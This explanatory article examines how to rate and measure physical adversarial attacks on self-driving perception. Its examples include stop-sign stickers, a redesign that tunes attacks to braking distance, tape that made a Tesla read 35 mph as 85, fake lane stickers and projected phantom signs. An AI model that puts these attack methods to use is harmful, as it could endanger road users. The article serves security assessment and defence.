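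*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World Machine Learning* (2023) extends a tool for drawing attack graphs, which map an intruder's possible routes through a network. Such graphs suit the pixel attack, where most of the difficulty lies in getting into the car's computer, but would add little for a sticker attack, which needs no intrusion.

### Rating a sticker under CVSS

Security teams already rate software flaws with a standard score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which also supplies one of the feasibility formulas that ISO/SAE 21434 allows. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, owns CVSS, which first appeared in 2005. FIRST published version 4.0 in November 2023 and adapted it to industrial equipment and connected devices, according to SC Media's *CVSS 4.0 keys in on threat intelligence metrics*.

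A CVSS score runs from 0 to 10 and starts from base metrics, which describe the flaw itself. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the calculation assumes the worst about current threats and the user's circumstances until someone enters better information. Sophos' *Prioritizing Patching* lists five base metrics for how an attacker can exploit a flaw and six for its impact. For a sticker that makes a sign recogniser misread a stop sign, a reasonable set of choices would be:

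| Base metric | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: network, adjacent, local or physical | Physical | The closest option |
| Attack complexity: low or high | Low | The recogniser has no special defence to get round |
| Attack requirements: none or present | Present | The sticker works only from some distances and angles |
| Privileges required: none, low or high | None | The attacker needs no account on the car |
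| User interaction: none, passive or active | None | The car drives past without anyone's help |
| Recogniser's confidentiality, integrity and availability: none, low or high for each | None, high, none | It gives a wrong label, but leaks nothing and keeps running |
| The same three for other systems | None, high, none | The planning software acts on the wrong label |

Assessors record their choices in a short string, in this case CVSS:4.0/AV:P/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N/VC:N/VI:H/VA:N/SC:N/SI:H/SA:N, and FIRST's online calculator converts it into a number.

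The first choice, "physical", is doubtful because *Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String* explains the term as having hands on the device, and the attacker touches the sign but never the car. CVSS rates physical access as the least severe option. That makes sense for a flaw that an attacker can exploit on only one device at a time, but a single sticker can affect every vulnerable car that passes.

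Clearer guidance could settle such questions. ESAcademy's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for CAN* provides guidance for devices on CAN, the network that connects a car's control units, so that different assessors reach consistent scores. Equivalent guidance for camera models would have to specify whether the road sign counts as part of the system.

The base metrics also don't record an attack's success rate. A sticker that works on 5% of passing cars gets the same string as one that works on 95%, unless the assessor lowers the integrity grade. The threat metrics let a user record whether an exploit has only been demonstrated or criminals already use it. Recording this would lower the score for most attacks in the research literature.

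The score can also leave out harm to people. Version 4.0 has a safety metric, but it belongs to a supplemental group that doesn't affect the score. Users can raise the score to reflect danger to people by adjusting the environmental metrics, which describe their own circumstances. However, the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of flaws, provides only base assessments. A reader who looked up the sticker attack there would find the same score whether the misread sign led to a crash or a short delay.

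CVSS measures severity, and the security company Rapid7 (2023) notes that the base score should not be used alone to assess risk. It also observes that few organisations have spent the time and money to calculate the optional metrics. Those metrics would show whether anyone uses a sticker attack and whether it could injure someone.

### AIVSS and autonomous agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, is developing an extension of CVSS called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang, who leads the project, writes in *Decoding the Future of AI Security* that the initial release was version 0.5. Version 0.8 followed on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

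AIVSS scores vulnerabilities in AI agents, which OWASP defines as systems that set and pursue goals, plan, and act through external tools. An assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for ten factors that can make a flaw more dangerous in an agent. These factors include how independently the agent acts and how many tools it can use, according to the summary *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. The score also accounts for the current threat and any protective measures. OWASP's document also discusses the difference between ordinal and interval scales, the problem that Krisper raised about risk matrices.

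OWASP lists ten core risks for agents, including misuse of tools and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions. A sign reading "Proceed" that misleads a vision-language model could count as such manipulation, particularly if the model also chooses the car's actions. A sticker that makes an ordinary classifier misread a stop sign fits the list less well, because the classifier has no goals to manipulate or tools to misuse. An assessor who used AIVSS anyway would need a CVSS score to start from, and would face the same doubts about physical access and success rates.

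### Should a model's weakness get a vulnerability number?

A flaw needs an entry in a catalogue before anyone can look up its score. The standard catalogue is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each known flaw a number and a description. MITRE maintains it with the backing of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model's general weaknesses should not get CVE numbers. It proposes two tests. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and the problem must be specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA argues that a stop sign altered so that a model reads it as a speed limit fails both tests, because the model applied its parameters as trained, and because every model of this kind can be fooled, so a number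 would tell users nothing new.

NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an input such as a search box. The database does what it was designed to do, and the fault lies with the application that passed the commands on. Likewise, NVIDIA wants applications to control who can query a model and to detect malicious inputs, and it argues that any CVE number should go to the application. It allows one possible exception for a model deliberately tampered with during training, because the altered parameters are a distinct object that users can identify and replace.

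The comparison works less well for a car. A web application can separate a search term from a command more reliably than a car can separate a harmless mark on a sign from a harmful one. A car also can't control who puts things in front of its camera. It can check a map for a missing stop sign, but the map may be out of date.

Some adversarial examples could also pass the second test. Suppose one version of a carmaker's software misses stop signs with a particular sticker on 80% of passes, and the next version misses them on 2%. The problem is then specific, repeatable and largely fixable, and a CVE number would be a good way for a fleet operator to track which cars still run the old version. NVIDIA could accept this with little change to its position, because the number could be assigned to the car's perception software, a product that includes the model.

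NVIDIA's objection is stronger against assigning a number to every adversarial sticker that works. Retraining a model against one pattern may leave it open to many others, and researchers could produce new patterns faster than carmakers could fix them. A catalogue full of such entries would be little help in deciding what to repair first. A sensible rule might be to number only failures that others can reproduce on a released product and that its maker can fix. This would exclude most attacks that researchers have tested only on their own models.

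## From a missed stop sign to a traffic violation

Researchers have tested most attacks only on a perception model, and several rating schemes take their success rates from those tests. Whether the model's mistakes make a car run a stop sign depends on how the rest of its software handles them. Researchers began arguing about this in 2017, but the first whole-system measurements for stop signs came about five years later.

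### The stop-sign dispute

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) began the dispute by testing altered stop signs photographed from two distances. Lu and colleagues printed the signs on A4 paper, so 0.5 and 1.5 metres stood in for the few metres between a car and a full-sized sign. At 0.5 metres, the object detector YOLO found 65% of the clean signs but only 29% of those altered by a multi-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car driving towards such a sign would read it correctly in most frames and usually make the right decision.

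Their evidence was thin because the detector missed most of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few correct detections to disrupt. One attack with a coarser pattern was also more effective at the longer distance.

In the same month, Eykholt and colleagues published *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which described stickers designed to fool a classifier from different distances and angles. The classifier misread a stop sign with these stickers in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

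Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt's own pictures and videos, and both found the stickered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that the classifier's input made the attack unrealistically easy. The sign was already cropped from the scene and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector never places its box exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within it.

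They did not claim that detectors were immune, and two months later they fooled both detectors themselves. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reports that the attack required large alterations but also worked on physical objects. Eykholt's group fooled a detector with stickers in 2018. These results showed that a physical attack on a detector was possible. They did not settle the original claim about the car's decision, because neither side had tested a car's driving software.

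### How many frames a car has

In the usual modular design, driving software acts on detections that a tracker has linked over time, not on single frames. The tracker starts a track once the detector has found an object in several frames in a row, and deletes the track only after several misses in a row. The planner treats a stop sign as present until its track is deleted.

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) with a camera that takes 20 frames a second, and its detector first finds the sign reliably at 30 metres. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, put the braking distance at this speed at about 15 metres. The number of frames before the car must brake is

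n = 20 × (30 − 15) / 13.4 ≈ 22.

With settings from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, four consecutive detections start a track and six consecutive misses delete it. With these settings, an attacker has 22 frames, just over a second, to stop a track from forming or to delete it. After deleting a track, the attacker must also prevent four consecutive detections, which would start a new one. Wang and colleagues consider errors in the last 15 metres unimportant because a car that has not started braking by then can't stop in time.

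One of the tested attacks hid the sign in 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If each frame is independent, the chance of six misses in a row is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million. Even an attack that hides the sign in half the frames has only a 1 in 64 chance of hiding it in any particular six.

Other trackers wait longer before deleting a track. One research design keeps a track for 40 missed frames, which is two seconds, or 27 metres at 30 mph. An attacker could not delete such a track within the 22 frames, and would have to prevent it from forming. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that an attack that succeeds in 98% of frames may still fail to affect tracking.

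However, the independence assumption makes the car seem safer than it probably is. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses a sign in one is likely to miss it in the next. Real misses probably come in longer runs than this calculation suggests.

### Five tests without a violation

Wang and colleagues tested Eykholt's RP₂ and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, all of which try to hide a stop sign. They chose the most effective published attack for each of four detectors. None of the designers could supply code, so the team rebuilt RP₂ and FTE and printed SIB from images its designers had shared. Their version of RP₂ succeeded in 61.0% of attempts under the original test conditions, close to the published 63.5%.

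They filmed the full-sized printed signs from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They put these detection rates into a driving simulator. Whenever the simulated car should have detected the sign, the software randomly dropped the detection as often as the detector had missed the sign at that distance. The remaining steps used a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard steering and speed controllers. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line. They did ten runs for each combination at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

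The table gives the results at speeds where the car stopped reliably for a clean sign. Wang and colleagues' component-level score is the share of frames missed, averaged over the nine stretches. The "clean sign" column gives the same average, calculated from their detection rates without an attack.

| Attack | Detector | Frames missed, clean sign | Frames missed, attacked sign | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
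| RP₂ | YOLO v2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

No attack caused a violation. In each case, the tracker still held the sign when the car reached its braking distance.

The component scores were also inflated. RP₂ had the highest, 71.2%, but YOLO v2 missed a clean sign in 66.4% of frames, so the attack added less than five percentage points. Most of the clean-sign misses occurred because the detector never detected the sign beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. Subtracting the baseline, as Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero proposed for their vase, would have shown this without a simulator.

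The zeros are uncertain because ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. The simulator also dropped each detection independently, so it produced fewer long streaks of misses than a real camera might.

The car's settings matter too. At 35 mph, the FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. With gentler braking, at 3.4, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with the tracker settings of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Gentle braking from this speed takes about 36 metres, so the car has to start braking much earlier, when the sign still looks small. Between 35 and 40 metres, YOLO v5 detected even a clean sign in only a quarter of frames, so some of these violations might have happened without the attack. Wang and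 colleagues don't compare the results with those for a clean sign at this setting.

### Designing the attack around the car

Wang and colleagues then changed the attacks to take the car's motion into account. They made two changes, which together they call SysAdv.

The first concerns the size of the sign in the image. A sign of width L at distance D appears with width s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. For a car moving at constant speed v with a camera that takes η frames a second, the number of frames per unit of s is

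dF/ds = ηLf / (v s²).

The car therefore records about four times as many frames with the sign near 50 pixels wide as with it near 100. Earlier attack designers weighted all sign sizes equally, which gave too much weight to the few frames where the sign is large and close.

The second change restricts the design to distances between the point where the detector first finds a clean sign and the braking distance. Making a pattern work at every distance is harder, and success in the last few metres is of little use.

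| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original → redesigned | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation figures are for the redesigned attacks, and the original attacks scored 0% in every case. The dashes mark speeds that Wang and colleagues left out because the car did not stop reliably even for a clean sign. Reaching the 10% figure required a further adjustment to make the attack's pattern smoother.

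The component score rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, while violations rose from zero to an average of 72%. The redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5 still hid the sign in fewer frames than the original RP₂ attack on YOLO v2 (62.3% compared with 71.2%), but it made the car run the sign in most trials at 30 mph and in all of them at 35 mph. The attacks targeted different detectors, but ranking them by component score would have put the original RP₂ attack, which caused no violations, above the FTE attack.

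For FTE, violations became more common as the car went faster. At 25 mph, a car can start braking as late as about 10 metres from the sign, and the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 rarely worked between 10 and 15 metres. At 35 mph, it needs about 20 metres to brake, and the attack hid the sign in more than 90% of frames between 20 and 35 metres.

An earlier simulation by Shen and colleagues found the opposite relationship. They tested RP₂, SIB and an attack called ShapeShifter in 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. RP₂ and SIB never caused a violation, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph, the lowest speed. ShapeShifter worked in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres of the sign. At 10 mph, the car takes over two seconds to cover this distance and needs only about the last two metres to stop, so the tracker had time to delete the sign's track before the car needed to brake. At 30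 mph, the car has to start braking before it is within 10 metres of the sign.

The distance at which an attack poses the greatest risk therefore increases with the car's speed. An assessor with only frame-by-frame results could learn more from the longest run of misses, and the distance at which it ends, than from the average across frames.

Stop signs may also be an unusually hard target. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from a detector. The original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned version led to collisions in 82%. The test didn't include an ordinary T-shirt for comparison, so some of these collisions may reflect the detectors' own weaknesses. Still, the finding that published attacks had no effect on driving applies only to the stop-sign attacks.

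Both stop-sign studies come largely from the same group at the University of California, Irvine, and both rely on simulation. Shen and colleagues compared ShapeShifter's effect on detection in the simulator with its effect in 20 physical drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. This supports using simulated images to test detection, but it is little evidence of whether a real car would have stopped. Another limitation is that SysAdv's violation rates are for a white-box attack.

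### Precision and safety come apart

A high component score can accompany safe driving for reasons other than tracking. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Zhang, Lou and colleagues attacked DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, two detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from a pair of cameras. They passed the detections for 600 recorded road scenes to a planner, which had to find a route to a point 15 metres ahead. Their "safe driving rate" is the share of scenes in which the planner produced a collision-free route.

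The tests used a digital attack that changes every pixel slightly and a small patch that makes the detector report an object that isn't there. The table shows average precision for the easiest class of objects and the safe driving rate when the car stays in its lane.

| Detector | Attack | Average precision | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN | None | 70.9% | 95.8% |
| DSGN | All pixels, one step | 22.0% | 96.0% |
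| DSGN | All pixels, three steps | Almost 0% | 95.8% |
| Stereo R-CNN | None | 56.5% | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN | Patch anywhere in the image | 53.2% | 80.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN | Patch where the car is heading | 47.8% | 54.7% |

The pixel attack destroyed DSGN's precision without making the planned routes less safe. The patch barely affected Stereo R-CNN's precision but cut its safe driving rate by up to 40 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the pixel attack mostly created ghost objects at the roadside, which lower precision but are not in the car's way. A single ghost object in the lane ahead can block the route, yet it barely lowers precision because it is one error among many correct detections.

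The drop to 54.7% came mostly from scenes where the planner found no route, rather than from crashes. With the patch where the car was heading, the planner found a route in 57.5% of scenes, compared with 96.4% without an attack. When it found no route, the car might have stopped. Of the routes it did find, 4.7% ended in a collision, up from 1.1%, so collisions occurred in about 2.7% of all scenes.

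The test may also understate the harm from the pixel attack. The detector could lose almost all its precision without consequences, perhaps because few scenes had anything in the car's path. The planner also worked from recorded images, so the test could not show whether small planning errors would grow over several seconds, as a closed-loop test could have. Still, the study shows that a ranking by precision can be wrong in either direction, because precision gives no extra weight to the objects that matter for the route.

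### How rarely researchers test the whole vehicle

Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving models and found a system-level evaluation in only 16 of 63 entries, or 25.4%. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. In comparable reviews of security research on drones and speech recognition, almost every attack paper tested the whole system. Cost explains part of the gap, since Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable research vehicle at $250,000. Simulation is cheaper, but each group had to adapt a simulator to its own attack.

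A later count used a stricter definition. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) counts an attack as system-level only if it manipulates the vehicle's environment and makes the vehicle itself break a safety or functional requirement. The team's search for papers from January 2017 to January 2024 returned 9,748 results, of which 21 qualified. The search terms were broad enough to catch papers on network security and much else, so the 21 are better compared with the 50 papers the team read in full. The team rejected the other 29, some for testing only on a dataset and others for attacking a vehicle without reporting how it behaved.

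Some of the 21 attacks would look minor or go unnoticed in a test of detection accuracy. SlowTrack, for example, adds fake boxes to overload a car's perception software and slow it down. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that it had a 95% success rate in causing crashes. A measure of missed objects does not record delay, so it would show no problem if the detector still found every real car.

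Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, propose four levels for how concrete the evidence for an attack is:

1. Someone has shown the weakness in a type of model that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection.
2. Someone has shown it on a relevant task, such as reading traffic signs.
3. Experiments have also shown it in a vehicle or a similar testbed, under safe conditions.
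4. Someone has reported it in a vehicle on the road.

They place four of the seven evasion entries in their overview at level 2, including the graffiti-like attack on signs. One attack with altered signs reaches level 3. The other two entries, at level 4 or between 3 and 4, are real incidents that were probably not attacks, such as a Tesla's collision with a truck.

The levels describe where researchers found a weakness, not how much it affects driving. A test that makes a parked car's sign reader display the wrong speed limit could reach level 3 without showing whether the car would have obeyed it. Wang and colleagues' simulations, which used real images of printed signs and a full driving system, provide better evidence about stopping than the parked-car test would, but it is unclear whether they count as a "similar testbed". An assessor would need to record the level and the measured effect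 separately. Tests on cars sold to the public can supply both if they measure what the car did.

### When a few frames are enough

How much a tracker protects a car depends on the design of the car's software. In an end-to-end system, one model turns camera images directly into driving commands, so an attack doesn't have to make a separate tracker lose the sign. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry overwhelmingly used separate modules and that end-to-end designs were only for demonstration. Two years later, Fernández Llorca and colleagues described end-to-end deep learning as becoming the predominant approach to planning.

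Several of the attacks that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues collected work on such systems. In one, lines painted on the road made a car turn the wrong way at a junction, and in another, a pattern on a billboard made it steer off the road. A wrong steering command also moves the car off course, so the next image is taken from the wrong position. Errors can then build up instead of being overridden by later frames, although a model that uses several past images may be less sensitive to this.

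*AD²*, a recent closed-loop study, found that perturbing only some of the frames was enough to degrade driving. An average over all frames would make such an attack look weak, because it would include frames the attacker did not need to alter. In simulated drone landings by Burbano and colleagues (2025), a single wrong decision was enough to cause a failure. Once the drone had landed on the roof with the misleading sign, correct readings in later frames could not undo the mistake.

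## Published attacks tested on production cars

Researchers choose the tracker, planner and brakes in a simulation, but a production car comes with its own, and outsiders can usually observe only its dashboard display and movement. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), by Ningfei Wang and colleagues, measured how well attacks from the research literature work on production cars. The team presented the study at the NDSS security conference in early 2025 and calls it the first large-scale measurement of its kind.

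The tests covered traffic sign recognition, the function that reads road signs and shows them to the driver. Some published attacks succeeded every time against one function of one car but did not transfer to the others, and overall success was much lower than the team expected from earlier papers. One car, labelled C1, resisted every attack, while two attacks succeeded against another, C2. No attack on a speed limit sign succeeded. UC Irvine (2025) nevertheless said in its press release that stickers on "stop or speed limit signs" can confuse self-driving vehicles.

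An average over several cars is hard to interpret when the results differ this much. If an attack always works on one model in five and never on the rest, its average success rate is 20%, but its rate on any given model is either 100% or 0%. Owners of the vulnerable model need to know the 100% figure, which an attacker can learn by testing the sticker on that model.

### How sign memory changes the odds

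The study's main proposed explanation for the low success rates is a design it calls spatial memorization. Once the car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign and keeps using it even if the camera no longer detects it. This is sensible because a lorry may block the view, and a speed limit still applies after the car has passed the sign. The trackers in the simulations instead delete an object after a set number of missed frames.

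Suppose a car gets n looks at a stop sign before it has to brake, and a hiding attack works on look i with probability hᵢ. If one correct reading stores the sign and later misses don't erase it, the attack has to work on every look. With independent looks, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is

P(hide) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ.

An attack that invents a sign needs only one false reading. If the car reads the fake sign on look i with probability aᵢ, the attack fails only when every look fails, so

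P(invent) = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ).

If a car takes ten independent looks during an approach, a hiding attack must work on all of them, so one that works on 90% of looks succeeds on about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). An inventing attack needs to work only once, so one that works on 10% of looks succeeds on about 65% of approaches (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A table of component-level results would rank the hiding attack higher, even though it succeeds on fewer approaches.

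*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* proposes two system-level measures that account for sign memory, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a sign appear. The two formulas above simplify the reasoning behind these measures and show why a single per-frame success rate can't be used for both kinds of attack.

The order of the failures also matters. Suppose a hiding attack always works on the first nine looks and always fails on the tenth. Its average success rate is also 90%, but the attack succeeds only if the tenth look comes too late for the car to stop. If that look comes before the braking point, the car stores the sign and the attack fails.

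Memory also prevents ShapeShifter from working the way it did in simulation, because a car that had stored the sign when it first detected it would still have stopped after its tracker lost the sign.

As in the tracker calculation, the independence assumption exaggerates the effect. If the attack worked on either all ten looks or none, the hiding attack would succeed on 90% of approaches and the inventing attack on 10%, the same as the component-level figures. Results on real cars should fall between these rates and those calculated assuming independence.

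A second assumption, about how many readings in a row the car needs before it stores a sign, matters even more. A designer worried about false signs could require several. The table gives the chances for the same two attacks over ten independent looks.

| Readings in a row needed to store a sign | Hiding attack, works on 90% of looks | Inventing attack, works on 10% of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
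| 2 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 99% | 1% |

Requiring a second reading before the car stores a sign reverses the result. Memory therefore protects a car against hiding attacks only if the car stores signs easily, which also makes it easier for false signs to be stored. An outsider who knows that a car has sign memory can't tell which attack the memory makes easier without also knowing how many readings the car requires.

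The results for individual cars also show that sign memory is only part of the explanation. C1 resisted every attack without sign memory, while two attacks succeeded against C2, which has it. The attacks may have failed on C1 because its camera or model differed too much from the ones they were designed for. A car that resists a sticker designed for another system can still be vulnerable to one designed for its own.

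### Wipers and lane markings on a Tesla

Earlier demonstrations usually involved one attack and one or two systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The attack used altered speed limit signs and required no knowledge of the classifier's internals. The same year, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent made a car steer the wrong way.

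Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla with Autopilot software version 2018.6.1. The team had already broken into the car's computer through a software flaw, so it could feed images directly to the models and read their outputs. Each query took at least a second, which the team found too slow for several standard black-box methods. At one second each, a thousand queries would take about 17 minutes, so for an attacker with a method that needs fewer queries, the main difficulty is gaining access to the car's computer.

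The lab first attacked the automatic wipers, which rely on a camera instead of a rain sensor. A digital change that people could hardly see raised the model's rain score for one image from 0.01 to 0.82. The attack did not work outside the computer, where nobody can alter every pixel, so the lab designed a new pattern by showing the car pictures on a screen and recording its response. A television displaying the finished pattern switched the wipers on.

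The lane tests had more serious consequences. The lab tried to hide a lane line with patches on the road, but this worked only when the patches were so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. It concluded that lane recognition was robust in ordinary conditions, and suspected that Tesla had trained the model on many broken and partly covered lines. But a model that can complete a broken line may also detect a line where there are only a few marks. When the lab put small stickers on the ground at a junction, the car treated them as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane.

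Creating a fake lane was therefore easier than hiding a real one. The same would be true of signs in a car that stores a sign after reading it once. The causes were probably different, since the lab attributed the lane result to training, but in both cases a feature that helps the car cope with missing information also makes false information more effective.

Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. It dismissed the wiper test because the television had stood directly in front of the windscreen. Tesla's reply about the lanes is about the resulting harm and does not refute the lab's finding about the stickers. It also depends on an attentive driver with enough time to react, and the test did not measure how often drivers would override Autopilot in time.

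Tesla treated the software flaw differently, saying it had fixed the main vulnerability with security updates in 2017 and 2018, before the lab reported this research. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised the lab's work, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019).

### A strip of tape

In February 2020, the security company McAfee published tests on a Tesla Model S and a Model X, both built in 2016 with a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera. Its researchers had designed stickers that made a classifier connected to a webcam misread speed limit signs. The stickers worked on the Teslas almost immediately. The researchers then removed stickers one by one until only a strip of black tape about two inches long remained on a 35 mph sign, and the car still displayed a limit of 85 mph.

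The strip of tape is barely a product of machine-learning research. The elaborate stickers helped the researchers find the weakness, but someone copying the attack wouldn't need them.

In the demonstration, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the testers braked well before it reached that speed, although some headlines implied that it had. The car adopted the misread limit only when the driver switched on cruise control by double-tapping the lever, and apparently only the first time.

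McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye about three months or more before publication. Both expressed interest, but neither announced plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye told reporters that a person could have misread the sign too, according to Business Insider. A statement apparently from Mobileye, in Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), added that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone but also use data such as crowdsourced maps. A map would help with a permanent 35 mph limit, but less with a temporary limit at roadworks that hadn't been mapped yet.

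The result was already partly out of date. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* notes that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and McAfee wrote that the newest Teslas did not appear to read speed signs at all. The tape did not fool a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, though McAfee called its testing of that car very limited. But cars stay on the road for many years, and Mobileye's cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles, an unknown share of which had the vulnerable version.

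### Projected pedestrians and half-second signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) attacked driver-assistance systems with "phantoms", images of things that were not there, shown with a projector or on a screen. They tested a Tesla Model X, with two generations of Autopilot hardware, and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but does not drive the car.

In one test, the group projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road as the Tesla approached at 18 mph on cruise control, and the car braked to 14 mph. In another, the group inserted a half-second image of a stop sign into an advertisement and played it on a television standing in for a digital billboard. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The Mobileye 630 gave false notifications in response to projected and displayed signs.

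The group also measured how briefly a phantom sign could appear and still be detected. The Tesla detected every sign shown for longer than 416 milliseconds on a screen two metres in front of it. At 30 mph, a car travels less than six metres in that time. An attacker hiding a real sign from a car that stores its readings has to keep the attack working for the whole approach, but a phantom sign may only need to appear for under half a second.

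The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have found nothing where the pedestrian appeared. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes even if only the camera detects an obstacle. This policy makes sense because ignoring a real pedestrian is usually worse than braking for a false one. With this policy, though, extra sensors may do little against attacks that create false objects, even when they would help against attacks that hide real ones.

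One remedy is to check an object before acting on it. The group trained a set of small models to detect whether the light, context, surface and depth around a sign look real. In tests on seven sign detectors, the check reduced the phantoms' success rate from 81–99.7% to 0.01%. A car with sign memory would need to run such a check before storing the sign.

Neither Mobileye nor Tesla accepted that phantoms exposed a vulnerability. According to the researchers' account in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*, Mobileye said that its system had seen an image of a street sign and that this was "good enough". Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had enabled an experimental stop-sign function that customers did not have. This is a fair objection to the early stop-sign tests, but the researchers answered that the change had not affected the braking for the projected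 pedestrian, or another test in which projected lane lines led the car towards oncoming traffic.

Mobileye's answer is reasonable if the system is meant to recognise pictures of signs, since a sign is itself a picture, but it is less convincing if the system is meant to tell the driver which rules apply on the road.

### A fake-sign test in 2025

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested fake signs on two production vehicles from leading brands. Its attack, DiffSign, was meant to make the cars report a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. On a sunny afternoon, the researchers drove each car past the fake sign ten times in each scenario, with the sign either directly ahead or off to the side.

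The overall success rate was 97%, far above the low rates in the NDSS study. The two results are compatible because the newer study used a different attack, tested it on only two vehicles, and tried only to make them detect invented signs, which sign memory can make easier. An attempt counted as a success when the false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen, so the 97% does not measure how often a car would have braked.

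After each pass, the researchers drove the car away from the site and made sure its sign memory was clear, following a protocol from earlier work. Otherwise, a sign stored on one pass could count as a success on the next.

The error could be large. Suppose a fake sign works on 20% of passes when the car's memory is empty, but once the car has stored the sign, it keeps it for the rest of the session. Over ten passes, the measured success rate would average 64%. In a test of a hiding attack, the measured rate would instead be too low, because one correct reading could make every later attempt fail.

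### What outsiders can establish

A test on a production car can prove that a failure is possible, but estimating how often it happens takes many more runs. Ten passes leave as much statistical uncertainty as the ten-run simulations did, and if they all take place on a sunny afternoon, they don't measure the failure rate in rain or at night.

A failed attack is harder to interpret. Testers usually can't tell whether the model read the sign correctly, or whether the car reused an earlier reading from memory or used map data instead of the camera's reading. The difference matters because a better sticker might defeat the model, while a car that relied on its map could still be fooled by a fake sign where the map has no entry. Tencent's team could examine some of these stages separately because it had hacked into the car, but few testers can do that, and carmakers fix the flaws that allow it.

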